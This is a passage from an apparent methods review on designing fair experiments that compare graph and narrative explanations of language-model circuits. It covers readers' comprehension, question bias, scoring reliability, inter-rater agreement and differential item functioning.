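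| Least-to-Most | Smaller problems solved in order | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its use on this problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

A false alarm means that the reader reported an error in a correct solution. The simple step-by-step format did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred the one with a plan. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match their performance. They also report that people raised the most false alarms with Least-to-Most, yet most often chose it afterwards as the format that makes errors easiest to locate. These readers were nearly right, since Least-to-Most had the second-highest score for finding the false step, but they seem to have missed that it also made them doubt correct solutions.

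Most of these percentages come from few answers. Each of the 50 people judged each format once, and only some of the solutions were correct, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% false alarms reflects only a handful of people's answers. For one of the three sets of problems, the researchers could plant errors only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so the scores for those two formats include questions that the other scores don't. And because everyone saw the same problem six times, a person who had already read a correct solution could use it to find the error in the next one.

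Plain step-by-step text came last in the mathematics study but first in this one. The studies compared it with different formats and used different problems, so the results are compatible. Still, a researcher could make a circuit graph look good or bad by choosing which kind of text to compare it with.

Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer. Because the correct dependency is hard to define in written reasoning, they measured how far readers agreed with each other rather than scoring responses as right or wrong. Agreement was modest at best in every format. For a circuit explanation, the list of idea units specifies every link, so researchers can check whether readers have identified the right one.

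### Diagrams added to a text

Educational research offers better measures than most of the AI studies, though its comparisons are narrower. McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning*, had people read a science text with or without a causal diagram. In their first experiment, the diagram improved understanding of the causal relationships but not memory for the main ideas, so a test of the main ideas alone would have missed its benefit.

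*The use of adjunct displays to facilitate comprehension of causal relationships* (2007) reports two experiments in which people read a text and then studied a causal diagram, studied a list or reread the text. Those who studied a diagram or a list were better at recalling the steps in each causal sequence and at solving new problems than those who reread the text. The rereading group also had extra time with the material, so longer study alone doesn't explain the benefit.

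The list is the more interesting comparison for circuits because it also helped, even though it has no boxes or arrows. The researchers attribute this to both displays making the causal structure explicit. If this is right, a narrative that states each of the nine links separately could do nearly as well as the Dallas graph, and one that buries them in long sentences would do worse. If an experiment compared the graph only with the second kind of narrative, a benefit that came from clear structure would look like a benefit of the drawing.

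Later studies in this line differ mainly in what they test. Verbrugge, Stas and Jaspaert (2017), in *Text, images and diagrams as information providers*, measured recall in secondary-school pupils, including some who read only a text and some who also had a causal diagram. Carbonneau, Marley and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Learning Benefits of Causal Diagrams Durable?*, tested whether any benefit lasts by having 194 undergraduates read about plate tectonics with or without a diagram. None of the AI studies above retested people later, although an engineer may need to remember a circuit for longer than a twenty-minute experiment.

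Andrew Gemino and Yair Wand faced a similar choice of measures in systems analysis, where people diagram how an organisation works before building software for it. Drawing on Mayer's experiments, they used problem-solving questions as well as questions about a diagram's contents, since people can look up a box or a line without understanding what it represents. Their work mainly compares one type of diagram with another, so it helps more with choosing measures than with choosing between graphs and text.

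Most of these experiments add a diagram to a text, so they leave out readers who have only the graph, as Mayer's comparisons do. They also don't show which part of a combined explanation people use or when they use it. To examine this, one of the studies in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) gave 24 people free access to a graph, a direct explanation and a story. Participants worked out the overall structure from the graph and the results of interventions, and turned to the text when they were unsure about something specific.

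If readers of a circuit behave in the same way, the narrative in a combined explanation may help mostly with the few links that confuse them. A test with only easy questions about the structure would then show no benefit from adding the narrative. Recording which part people look at before each answer would help show whether they didn't need the narrative or just didn't read it.

### The winner on each measure

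The clearest evidence that results depend on the measure comes from single studies, where the readers and materials stay the same. Delarue's participants scored higher with the text but then ranked the graph first. Wang's participants corrected more of the AI's mistakes with whichever format got lower satisfaction ratings. Differences between studies are harder to attribute to the measure, because the subject, the readers and the quality of the text also change.

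Readers sometimes prefer the format that they perform best with. In the mathematics study, the interactive graph had both the best scores for finding errors and the highest ratings for overall satisfaction. So researchers can't correct for a misleading rating by assuming the opposite, and have to measure the performance they care about.

| Measure | Study | Which format led | Main reason for caution |
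|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with statements about the system | Delarue and colleagues | Text, over the graph | One statement repeated the text |
| Ranking of formats | Delarue and colleagues | Graph | Measures preference, not comprehension |
| Correcting the AI's mistakes, verbal puzzles | Wang and colleagues | Graph | People can reject a wrong answer without understanding the reasoning |
| Correcting the AI's mistakes, visual puzzles | Wang and colleagues | Text | The graph did not refer directly to the pictures |
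| Satisfaction, verbal puzzles | Wang and colleagues | Text | Each person rated only one format |
| Satisfaction, visual puzzles | Wang and colleagues | Graph | Each person rated only one format |
| Questions about the main point and the disagreement | Parulekar and colleagues | No clear winner | Only 72 answers per format |
| Mental effort | Parulekar and colleagues | Graph | The graph left out most of the reasoning |
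| Finding a planted error in mathematics | Zhou and colleagues | Interactive graph with text | Interactive text was only six points behind |
| Finding a planted error in six kinds of text | Lim and colleagues | Simple step-by-step text | Few answers, and no graph |
| Memory for main ideas | McCrudden and colleagues | No clear winner between text and text with a diagram | Main ideas are not the causal links |
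| Recall of causal steps, and new problems | *The use of adjunct displays to facilitate comprehension of causal relationships* | Text followed by a diagram or a list, over rereading | Nobody had the diagram without the text |

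## Matching content, questions and conditions across formats

In several of these studies, one format had an advantage unrelated to whether it was a graph or a text. Delarue's text readers had just seen the wording of one test statement, and Parulekar's graph showed two selected routes, while another format showed 12 full attempts. Researchers who compare circuit formats can avoid most such problems if they decide in advance what each format contains, how readers answer and how long they study.

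### Equal information and equal ease

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two kinds of equivalence that help to decide what a fair comparison has to match. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. According to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences* (2024), the idea grew out of a 1970s debate about whether people have image-like mental representations.

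A fair comparison needs the first kind of equivalence but not the second. If a graph and a narrative were also equally easy to use for every purpose, there would be no difference between them to measure.

Larkin and Simon attribute the difference in ease to how each format organises facts. Sentences form a sequence, so a reader who needs several facts may have to search for each one separately. A diagram organises facts by location, often putting related ones in the same place. Their model of someone solving a geometry problem uses 48 facts. Applying a rule with ten conditions to a list of sentences takes ten searches, each through half the list on average, or 10 × 24 = 240 checks. In a diagram, the same ten facts are in one or two places, so 24 or 48 checks are enough. These numbers describe a computer model, and Larkin and Simon did not time people.

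In the Dallas graph, three arrows end at the *say Austin* box, so a reader can see in one place what activates that group. A reader of the narrative has to collect the same three links from different sentences. But the narrative is probably quicker for finding what *Texas* and *say a capital* have in common, because one sentence describes both groups, while a reader of the graph has to compare the arrows leaving two boxes. A test with only one of these kinds of question would favour one format, even though both formats contain both answers. Researchers should therefore include more than one kind of question and choose questions that reflect how people use circuits.

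### From one list to every format

The 63-word Dallas narrative and the graph aren't quite informationally equivalent. Besides ranking *state* below *Dallas*, which identical arrows can't do, the narrative leaves unit 6 implicit. Readers have to work out that *say Austin* makes "Austin" more likely, while the graph has an arrow for it. This 50-word version fixes both problems:

> *Dallas* and *state* both activate the *Texas* group, while *capital* activates the *say a capital* group. *Texas* and *say a capital* each make "Austin" more likely directly. *Texas*, *say a capital* and *Dallas* also each directly activate the *say Austin* group, which makes "Austin" more likely.

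Leaving out strengths is the simplest choice here because the nine units don't contain any. If a question requires them, every format has to include them. An attribution graph has a number for every edge, but prose with nine numbers would be tiring to read. A reasonable compromise is to use two levels, shown as thick and thin arrows in the graph and as "strongly" and "weakly" in the narrative. Both formats then need the same note explaining the levels.

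Prose also puts the circuit's parallel branches in an order. Glenberg, in *Integration of Pictures and Discourse*, describes experiments that show how this order can mislead readers. Students read about four-step procedures, such as writing a term paper, in which the second and third steps happen at the same time. Half read only the text, and half also had a flowchart.

The experimenters then measured how strongly readers connected certain steps. The first and third steps, for example, are consecutive in the procedure but further apart in the text. Students who had read only the text tended to remember the order of the sentences, while those with the flowchart remembered the order of the procedure. In another condition, the flowchart followed the order of the text, and comprehension was worse than with no picture.

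For the Dallas circuit, half of the narrative readers could get a version that starts with the *Texas* branch and half a version that starts with the *capital* branch. Numbering the sentences and arrows of a combined explanation from 1 to 9 helps readers find the matching arrow, but it might also make two parallel branches look like one sequence. Researchers could instead use letters in a random order, which would help readers just as much. Emphasis is easier to control, since the writer can leave out words like "crucially" and the illustrator can use the same colour for every arrow.

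The graph also has an advantage because readers can see which links are absent, such as one from *capital* to *Texas*. The narrative doesn't mention that link either, but its readers can't tell whether the link doesn't exist or the writer left it out. Adding the sentence "This explanation includes every link in the simplified circuit" to every format fixes this.

Lindsey and colleagues simplify the graph by removing nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, so a weak effect may exist even where there is no arrow. In this case, the original model behaves as the missing arrow suggests, since suppressing *capital* leaves *Texas* largely unchanged. Even so, a question about a missing link should begin with "According to the explanation".

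### Checking narratives against graphs

Nine links are few enough for a person to check. With larger circuits, researchers increasingly have a language model write the narrative, and some also automate the checking. ELIA, the circuit-tracing tool by Eidt and Feldhus, does this in several steps:

1. A language model writes a narrative from the graph and a summary of its data.
2. The same model goes through its own text and lists every factual claim.
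3. Software compares claims about numbers, active features and connections with the stored data.
4. For more general claims, the model judges whether they are plausible given the data.
5. The user sees each claim marked as verified or contradicted, along with the evidence.

On the circuit page, 297 of 308 claims passed, or 96.4%. The paper's text describes these scores as "uniformly perfect", but its table lists the 11 failures. To keep the model from confirming its own mistakes, Eidt and Feldhus restrict it with fixed rules and use direct comparison where they can.

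The published examples show that vague claims can still pass the check. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the narrative includes the claim that the early layers "dissect and encode the fundamental elements of the input text". The checker accepts this because it matches a "well-established general principle" about early layers. The claim may be true, but it would fit almost any circuit, so the reader learns nothing about this one. A simple way to find such claims is to check the narrative against the graph of a different circuit. Any claim that still passes isn't specific to the first circuit.

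Some specific claims pass after only part of the claim is checked. On another of ELIA's pages, one claim in the narrative is that the word "of" helped connect "capital" to "France" and so ensured that the model answered "Paris". The checker passed this claim because the word's average influence was above a threshold. That supports the claim that the word mattered, but not the account of what it did.

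A claim checker can't detect what a narrative leaves out, which is its most important limit for comparing formats. Suppose someone describes the Dallas circuit with "*Dallas* activates *Texas*, and *Texas* makes 'Austin' more likely." Both claims are correct, so the narrative scores 100%, but it contains only two of the nine units, or 22%. Researchers need to measure both the percentage of claims that are correct and the percentage of units that the narrative includes.

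*Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) automates the writing of a narrative explanation for the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink with "Mary". The pipeline identifies six important attention heads, which are components that move information between words. It then produces a one- or two-sentence explanation of the output, using either a template or a language model.

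The model's explanations scored 99% for quality and the templates 60%. But the score only measures how many of five things an explanation mentions: specific heads, attention percentages, the predicted name, the indirect object and the subject. The templates gave no actual percentages and didn't name the subject, so they met three of the five criteria, or 60%. In the paper's example, the model's sentence meets all five criteria but mentions only one of the six heads, while the template mentions two. The model's explanations were also longer, averaging 47 words compared with 21 for the templates.

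Mahale separately measures whether the six heads account for the model's behaviour. They contribute 61.4% of its preference for "Mary" over "John", yet the paper reports a "sufficiency" of 100%, which is hard to reconcile with its formula of adding up the heads' contributions. Switching off all six heads reduced the preference by only 22%, less than the 28.8% reduction from switching off six random heads. Mahale attributes the 22% figure to backup mechanisms in the model and acknowledges that no people evaluated the explanations. None of these scores measures whether the narrative matches a graph of the same circuit.

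A more direct check follows from Larkin and Simon's definition. Someone who hasn't seen the graph reads the narrative and writes down every link it contains, and someone else does the same for the graph. If both list the same nine links in the same directions, the formats are close enough to compare. Any missing or extra link shows what to fix.

### Questions that don't come from either format

Question writers should see only the list of idea units, much as Parulekar's key writers worked without seeing the graphs. If they see one of the formats, they will tend to ask about whatever stands out in it and to use its words. The list is also made of words, so it is slightly closer to the narrative, and it is worth checking each question for borrowed phrases.

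| Question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Which arrow goes around *Texas*?" | Describes the drawing | "*Texas* is inactive. Which groups can still activate *say Austin*?" |
| "What does *Dallas* activate directly as well?" | Repeats the narrative | "Name every group that *Dallas* activates." |
| "What is the second step?" | Assumes one order for parallel branches | "What has to become active before *Texas* can activate *say Austin*?" |

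The last question in the right-hand column is still ambiguous, as a reader could reasonably answer "*Texas*", "*Dallas*" or "*Dallas* or *state*". "Which groups activate *Texas*?" is clearer. Replacing a format's wording often makes a question vaguer.

Researchers can test the finished questions by showing people both formats and asking them to guess which one the question writer had seen. If people choose the same format for a question more often than chance would predict, the question probably contains a trace of that format. Multiple-choice options should also appear in random order, because options that follow the graph's left-to-right order or the narrative's order give some readers an extra cue.

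### Matching the task to the format

People remember better when a test requires the kind of thinking they did while studying, an effect psychologists call transfer-appropriate processing. Matuschak's *Transfer-appropriate processing* summarises a 1977 experiment in which some people thought about what words meant and others thought about what the words rhymed with. Thinking about meaning usually helps memory more, but when the test involved rhymes, the people who had thought about rhymes did better.

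Understanding a circuit is very different from remembering words. Schnotz and Bannert (2003) ran a more comparable experiment with 60 university students, reported in *Construction and interference in learning from multiple representation*. The students read a 2,750-word text about time differences around the world, divided into 22 cards on a screen. One group had only the text. Another also had "carpet" diagrams, which show the earth as a flat strip moving along a line of time. The third had the text and "circle" diagrams, which show the earth from above the North Pole, rotating through the times of day.

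All the students then answered two kinds of multiple-choice question. In time-difference questions, they had to work out the day and time in one city from those in another. Circumnavigation questions were about travelling around the world, for example why Magellan's sailors thought it was Wednesday when it was Thursday. Both kinds of diagram contained the information needed to answer both kinds of question.

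| Group | Time differences (out of 16) | Circumnavigation (out of 16) | Total (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10.30 | 10.15 | 20.45 |
| Text and carpet diagrams | 9.05 | 8.50 | 17.55 |
| Text and circle diagrams | 7.20 | 10.85 | 18.05 |

The carpet group did better than the circle group on time differences but worse on circumnavigation. The difference between the two patterns was clear (p < .001), although the groups differed significantly only on circumnavigation (p = .049) and not on time differences (p = .102) when each was tested separately. Researchers who used only one kind of question would have recommended different diagrams depending on which kind they chose.

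Adding a diagram didn't clearly help with either task. Students who had the circle diagram did significantly worse on the time-difference task than students who had only the text. Schnotz and Bannert think the circle gave students a mental model that was awkward for that task. So even a diagram that matches the task may only avoid this kind of harm, at least for students who can already understand the text.

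This experiment shows that the type of question can determine which format works better, but it doesn't show that drawn answers favour readers of graphs, because every student answered in the same way. The way people answer could plausibly affect results for circuits, but this is still a guess.

| Way of answering | Who may have an advantage | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Narrative readers, who can reuse phrases | Accept drawings and give them equal credit |
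| Drawing | Graph readers, who can copy the layout | Accept sentences and ignore where the boxes are |
| Choosing an option | Readers of whichever format the options resemble | Write the options from the list and randomise their order |
| Predicting the effect of an intervention | Graph readers, if they can trace the arrows while answering | Take the explanation away, or include questions that need more than tracing |

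Researchers can also measure the advantage by randomly having half of each group write their answers and the other half draw them. Suppose the average numbers of idea units recalled were as follows:

| | Writing | Drawing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph readers | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Narrative readers | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In this invented example, narrative readers score one unit higher on the written test, and graph readers score three units higher on the drawn test. Averaging the two tests puts graph readers one unit ahead, but the average is fair only if each group gains about as much from its preferred way of answering. If graph readers gain more from drawing than narrative readers gain from writing, the average still favours the graph. It is safest to report both groups' scores on both tests.

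### With or without the explanation

A format that is easy to search helps readers on every question of an open-book test, but on a closed-book test it helps only while they study. Formats can therefore rank differently on the two kinds of test. For example, hiding the explanation from Bin Rawshan's participants hurt their performance when it consisted of rules but made little difference when it consisted of weights.

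Neither open-book nor closed-book tests are fairer in general, because people use explanations in both ways. An engineer might consult an explanation of a circuit while changing a model, whereas someone who read it last month might have to rely on memory when they notice odd behaviour. A study can include both kinds of test, as long as the closed-book questions come first.

Letting readers take notes complicates this distinction. Larkin and Simon say that everyone they observed with a written problem about pulleys drew a sketch. If readers of the Dallas narrative can take notes, many will probably draw their own graph. The study would then compare a graph that researchers provided with one that readers had to make. Researchers comparing formats should either forbid notes while people study or collect everyone's notes and report how many contain a drawing.

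### Time, training and prior knowledge

If everyone has the same study time, a difference in scores can't be due to one group spending longer. But a limit that is too short puts longer formats at a disadvantage, and a generous one leaves fast readers with nothing to do. Letting people choose their own time is more realistic, although the format with the best scores may then be the one people spend longest on. Schnotz and Bannert let students set their own pace and found no significant difference in study time between the groups.

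If readers spend longer on one format than another, researchers shouldn't simply adjust the scores statistically for time spent. The format itself may cause the extra time, for example by making readers curious or confused, and the adjustment would then remove part of the format's effect. It is better to give every reader the same amount of time, or to report scores and times separately.

Larkin and Simon point out that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it, which they suggest may be why physics students refuse to draw diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interactive graphs take some time to learn. Nearly all study participants have years of practice reading prose, but many have never seen an attribution graph, so comparing the two formats without first training participants partly tests which format is more familiar.

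Schnotz and Bannert began with a practice phase on an unrelated topic. In a study of circuit explanations, participants could practise with a graph and a narrative about something like a heating system, answer a few questions and then see the correct answers. Everyone should practise with both formats, because training only the graph readers would also prepare them better for the questions. A few minutes of practice won't make participants experts, so the results would apply to beginners who know what the arrows in a graph mean.

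Differences between readers can also hide or exaggerate a format's effect. In *Pictorial enhancement of text memory* (1992), pictures of relationships in a text improved memory for those relationships in people with high or moderate reading skill, but not in less skilled readers. Without pictures, readers at the three skill levels did not differ in recall. A study that tests only good readers might therefore find that adding a graph helps, even if it wouldn't help many other readers.

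Schnotz and Bannert tested prior knowledge, verbal ability and spatial ability, and checked that their groups were similar on all three. A study of the Dallas circuit could use a short reading test and a few questions about language models. Researchers can then randomly assign people to formats within each level of experience, so that experts don't end up in one group by chance.

### Extra controls for the combined format

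Readers of the combined format get more material, see every idea unit twice, and probably study for longer if they can choose how long to spend. Any of these could raise their scores even if graphs and prose don't complement each other.

In one experiment Glenberg reports, readers understood a text best when pictures accompanied it, but pictures shown after the text also improved comprehension. Readers who saw the pictures afterward couldn't use them while reading, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on going back and forth between text and picture. Glenberg suggests that pictures leave a separate memory of their own, but hadn't yet established this. In the flowchart experiments, control conditions did rule out repetition as the only reason readers benefited.

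Fixing the study time only partly solves the problem, because graph readers may stop looking after a minute. Researchers can control repetition by giving every reader two panels. Graph readers see two drawings of the same circuit, one running bottom to top and the other left to right. Narrative readers see two versions of the text that start with different branches. Readers of the combined format see one drawing and one text. Every reader then sees each idea unit twice, but only the combined group sees it in two formats.

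The disadvantage is that hardly anyone would publish two drawings of the same small circuit, and readers may waste time looking for differences between them. A note that both panels contain the same links should help. Researchers who only want to know whether adding a narrative to their usual graph helps can use single panels instead, but they won't learn whether the narrative helps because it is prose.

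Text may also be redundant next to a graph that already shows the same links, as in Mayer's work on captions. When every group sees two panels, each format has some redundancy, so redundancy no longer puts only the combined format at a disadvantage.

### A protocol for the Dallas circuit

This study compares three formats and includes a group that receives no explanation. People in that group still need to know the components' names to understand a question about *say Austin*.

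| Group | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Drawing from bottom to top | Drawing from left to right |
| Narrative | Text that starts with the *Texas* branch | Text that starts with the *capital* branch |
| Combined | One of the two drawings | One of the two texts |
| No explanation | The names of the six groups and the output | The same names in a different order |

In the combined group, equal numbers of participants see each of the four possible pairs, so that one particularly good drawing or text can't determine the result. In every group, half see the panels with their positions reversed.

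**Preparation**

1. People who know the circuit agree on the nine idea units and a few rules for unclear answers.
2. Two people make the drawings and texts from this list. Others, who haven't seen the list, write down the links from each panel, and the makers correct any differences.
3. People who have seen only the list write three sets of questions of similar difficulty, along with an answer key based on the explanation. For example, each set could ask which groups can still activate *say Austin* when a different group is off:

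| Set | Group that is off | Groups that can still activate *say Austin* |
|---|---|---|
| A | *Texas* | *Dallas*, *say a capital* |
| B | *say a capital* | *Texas*, *Dallas* |
| C | *Dallas* | *Texas* (because *state* can still activate it), *say a capital* |

4. A few people try the whole procedure with each format. The researchers rewrite any unclear question and check that the study time is long enough.

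**First session**

1. Participants take the reading test and answer the questions about language models. The researchers then assign them to groups.
2. Everyone practises with a graph and a narrative about the heating system.
3. Everyone studies their panels for four minutes without taking notes. The two texts together take about 25 seconds to read once, so this leaves time for careful study. Participants know that a test will follow.
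4. They rate their mental effort, then spend two minutes on an unrelated puzzle so that they can't answer simply by repeating the last thing they read.
5. They explain the circuit from memory by writing, drawing or both.
6. They answer the first set of questions, still closed-book, and give their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

The people given only the names follow the same steps, but they can skip the explanation in step 5 if they have nothing to say. Nobody receives feedback on the test, because feedback would act as a second explanation.

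**Second session, one week later**

1. Participants explain the circuit again from memory.
2. They answer a second set of questions, also closed-book.
3. They get their own panels back and answer the last set open-book.
4. They see a single drawing, a single text and the two combined, and say which they would choose for a new circuit.

The open-book questions have to wait until the second session, because rereading the explanation after the first test would refresh people's memory and spoil the delayed test. Each third of every group takes the question sets in a different order (A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B), so that no set is always the delayed or the open-book one. The first test is also practice, and people who remembered more during it may benefit more from it. The delayed scores therefore measure how well people remember an explanation after reading it and answering questions about it once,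 not after reading alone.

Some participants won't return after a week. If those who struggled with the graph are especially likely to drop out, the graph group's average will rise even though nobody understood the graph better. Researchers should report how many people left each group and how they scored in the first session. They should also compare the groups' first-session scores using everyone who took that test, including those who didn't return.

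## Scoring, biased questions and the number of readers needed

Researchers can compare two groups of readers by subtracting one group's average score from the other's, but a gap of one mark is large if nearly everyone scores within a mark of the average and small if scores run from zero to full marks. They therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, to get the effect size, d. *What Works with Designing Effective Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2025) gives an example in which one group averages 12 and the other 10, with a standard deviation of 5, so d = (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4.

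In *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, Brysbaert (2019) recommends planning for an effect of d = 0.4 when there is no better estimate, because replications and meta-analyses in psychology find effects of about that size on average. If graph readers lead by this modest amount, a randomly chosen graph reader will outscore a randomly chosen reader from the other group 61% of the time.

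### Correcting for guesses

Some right answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky. The usual correction subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (options per question − 1)

On a test of 12 questions with four options each, someone who guesses every answer can expect 3 right and 9 wrong, for a score of 3 − 9/3 = 0. A reader with 9 right and 3 wrong scores 9 − 3/3 = 8. The formula assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random, which is often false. For example, a reader who has forgotten the whole Dallas explanation can still rule out "Albany".

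If everyone answers every question and all the questions have the same number of options, correcting for guessing doesn't affect the comparison between formats, because it multiplies the gap and the standard deviation by the same factor and so leaves d unchanged. The correction matters when readers can skip questions, because otherwise those who guess freely have an advantage over those who skip. It also shows more accurately how much people understood. Chromik's online participants averaged 2.66 out of eight, where guessing would give 1.86, so they got only 13% of the way from guessing to full marks.

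### Choosing questions in a pilot

Questions that nearly everyone gets right caused the ceiling effect in ELIA's test, and questions that nearly everyone gets wrong are just as useless for comparing formats. If a share p of readers answer a question correctly, the variance of its marks is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the readers are right but only about 0.05 when 95% are.

A pilot with a few dozen readers will reveal most of these questions. A reasonable rule is to rewrite any question that more than 90% of readers get right, or that they answer no better than they would by guessing. But if 27 of 30 pilot readers get a question right, the true rate among all readers could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%, so borderline questions are worth reviewing before deleting them.

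The pilot should include readers of every format, because a question may be easy with the graph and hard with the narrative. Researchers shouldn't delete a question only because the formats differ on it, since that difference may be what they want to measure. They also shouldn't use the pilot to estimate the effect size d, because small samples give unreliable estimates. Brysbaert illustrates this with studies comparing the vocabularies of older and younger adults. Older adults know more words on the whole, but in studies of about 20 people the effect size ranged from −1.5 to 2.5.

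### The reliability of a short test

Reliability is how far readers' scores would stay the same if they took another, equivalent test. It runs from 0, where scores are pure luck, to 1. A longer test is more reliable because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. If r is the average correlation between two single questions, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with n of them:

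reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, four questions have a reliability of 0.50, eight have 0.67 and 16 have 0.80, which is the level Brysbaert recommends. The four transfer questions about the Dallas circuit would therefore be too few on their own.

Low reliability makes a real effect look smaller, because luck adds to the standard deviation but not to the gap between the averages. The measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A format that would lead by d = 0.4 on a perfectly reliable test leads by only 0.28 on a test with a reliability of 0.50, so researchers need twice as many readers to detect it. Brysbaert describes a replication study in which people learned Swahili words. The effect was 0.30 across all 48 word pairs, but only 0.12 for a single pair.

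Adding questions about a second circuit would raise the reliability and test more of what readers understood. The Dallas circuit has only nine links, so 16 questions about them would soon repeat each other. Asking about the shortcut in four different wordings, for example, would raise the reliability without testing any more of what readers understood.

### Agreement between scorers

Answers in the reader's own words or drawings need two scorers, at least for a sample. The simplest check is the percentage of judgements on which they agree, but two people who hand out marks at random will also agree some of the time. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that allows for this. According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, the first table in his paper concerned two psychologists sorting people into three diagnoses. The formula is

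kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that two people score 50 recall answers for two of the nine idea units:

| | Unit 9, the shortcut | Unit 1, *Dallas* activates *Texas* |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the mark | 20 | 44 |
| Only scorer A gives it | 3 | 3 |
| Only scorer B gives it | 2 | 2 |
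| Neither gives it | 25 | 1 |
| **Observed agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.23** |

For unit 9, scorer A gives the mark to 46% of readers and scorer B to 44%. If they did so at random, both would give it 0.46 × 0.44 = 20% of the time and both would refuse it 0.54 × 0.56 = 30% of the time, so they would agree 50% of the time. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

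The scorers agree equally often on unit 1, but kappa is far lower because nearly every reader recalled that link. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, describes a real comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal samples in which agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate, but also warns that kappa can understate agreement. The low kappa for unit 1 does reflect some disagreement, since both scorers rejected only one of the six answers that either rejected, but those six answers hardly affect the average score. McHugh's advice to report both figures, based on at least 30 answers, is sensible here. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that kappas from different studies can't be compared reliably.

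Disagreement between scorers adds noise to the marks, and Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, notes that it therefore affects the power of later tests. A bias that both scorers share is a worse problem for a comparison of formats, and kappa can't detect it. If both scorers are strict with drawings and lenient with sentences, they may agree perfectly and still put graph readers at a disadvantage. To check for this, someone could redraw ten of the written answers as diagrams and add them to the answers being scored, without telling the scorers. The drawn and written versions should get the same marks.

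### When a question favours one format

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Test designers usually look for DIF between men and women or between native speakers and others. For example, *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* gave 22 questions on Newton's mechanics to 239 Swiss students and checked the questions for DIF between such groups. In a study that compares explanation formats, the readers of each format are a group.

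A simple model separates the influences on an answer:

logit P(correct) = ability − difficulty + format effect + format-by-question effect

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of a correct answer, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. Each reader has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The format effect is an advantage that one format gives on every question, and the format-by-question effect is an extra advantage on one question. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of this kind for drug trials and points out that the last term is the same as DIF caused by the treatment.

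Suppose that two of eight questions about the Dallas circuit ask about the drawing: "Which arrow goes around *Texas*?" and "How many arrows end at *say Austin*?" To keep the arithmetic simple, every reader has an ability of 0 and every question has a difficulty of 0. Graphs and narratives work equally well, so the format effect is 0, but graph readers get an extra 2 on the two questions about arrows.

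| | Narrative readers | Graph readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on each of the six fair questions | 50% | 50% |
| Chance on each of the two arrow questions | 50% | 88% |
| Expected score out of 8 | 4.00 | 4.76 |

Graph readers lead by 0.76 marks although they understood the circuit no better. In a real study, where abilities vary, the standard deviation might be about 2 marks, which would make d a little under 0.4. Two biased questions are enough to produce an effect as large as researchers hope to find. *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) reports a similar effect in patients' answers about depressive symptoms. Two groups, one of them on dialysis, seemed to differ, but the difference came mainly from a single question about enjoyment and was no longer significant once the model allowed for DIF.

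We can't tell from the model which questions are fair. It predicts the same answers whether the format effect is 0, with an extra 2 on the arrow questions, or 0.5, with an extra 1.5 on the arrow questions and −0.5 on the other six. Gilbert and colleagues define the main effect as the effect on the average question, so their version would give 0.5. Someone who read only that number would conclude that graphs are better and that six questions are biased against them.

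Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which questions to trust, and use these as anchors. They can then compare readers who did equally well on the anchors. Suppose that 50 graph readers and 50 narrative readers each got three of the six fair questions right. If 44 of the graph readers and 25 of the narrative readers answer an arrow question correctly, the odds of a correct answer are 44/6 = 7.3 and 25/25 = 1. The odds ratio is 7.3, and its natural logarithm is 2, the effect built into the example. The Mantel-Haenszel method averages such ratios across the score levels. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write science tests, recommends this method for small samples because more elaborate models need over 500 people in each group.

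The tutorial matches people on their total scores, which is standard practice. Here that would be a mistake, because the total includes the arrow questions. A graph reader with 5 out of 8 probably got more of the arrow questions right and fewer of the others than a narrative reader with the same total, so the fair questions would seem to favour the narrative. Two groups can also have identical distributions of total scores even though some questions are biased, as a simulated test in *Checking Equity* shows.

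Statistical significance is a poor guide to which questions matter, because a small study will miss even serious differences and a large one will flag tiny ones. The second problem is one reason researchers also sort DIF into negligible, moderate and large, as *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains.

### Bias or a real benefit?

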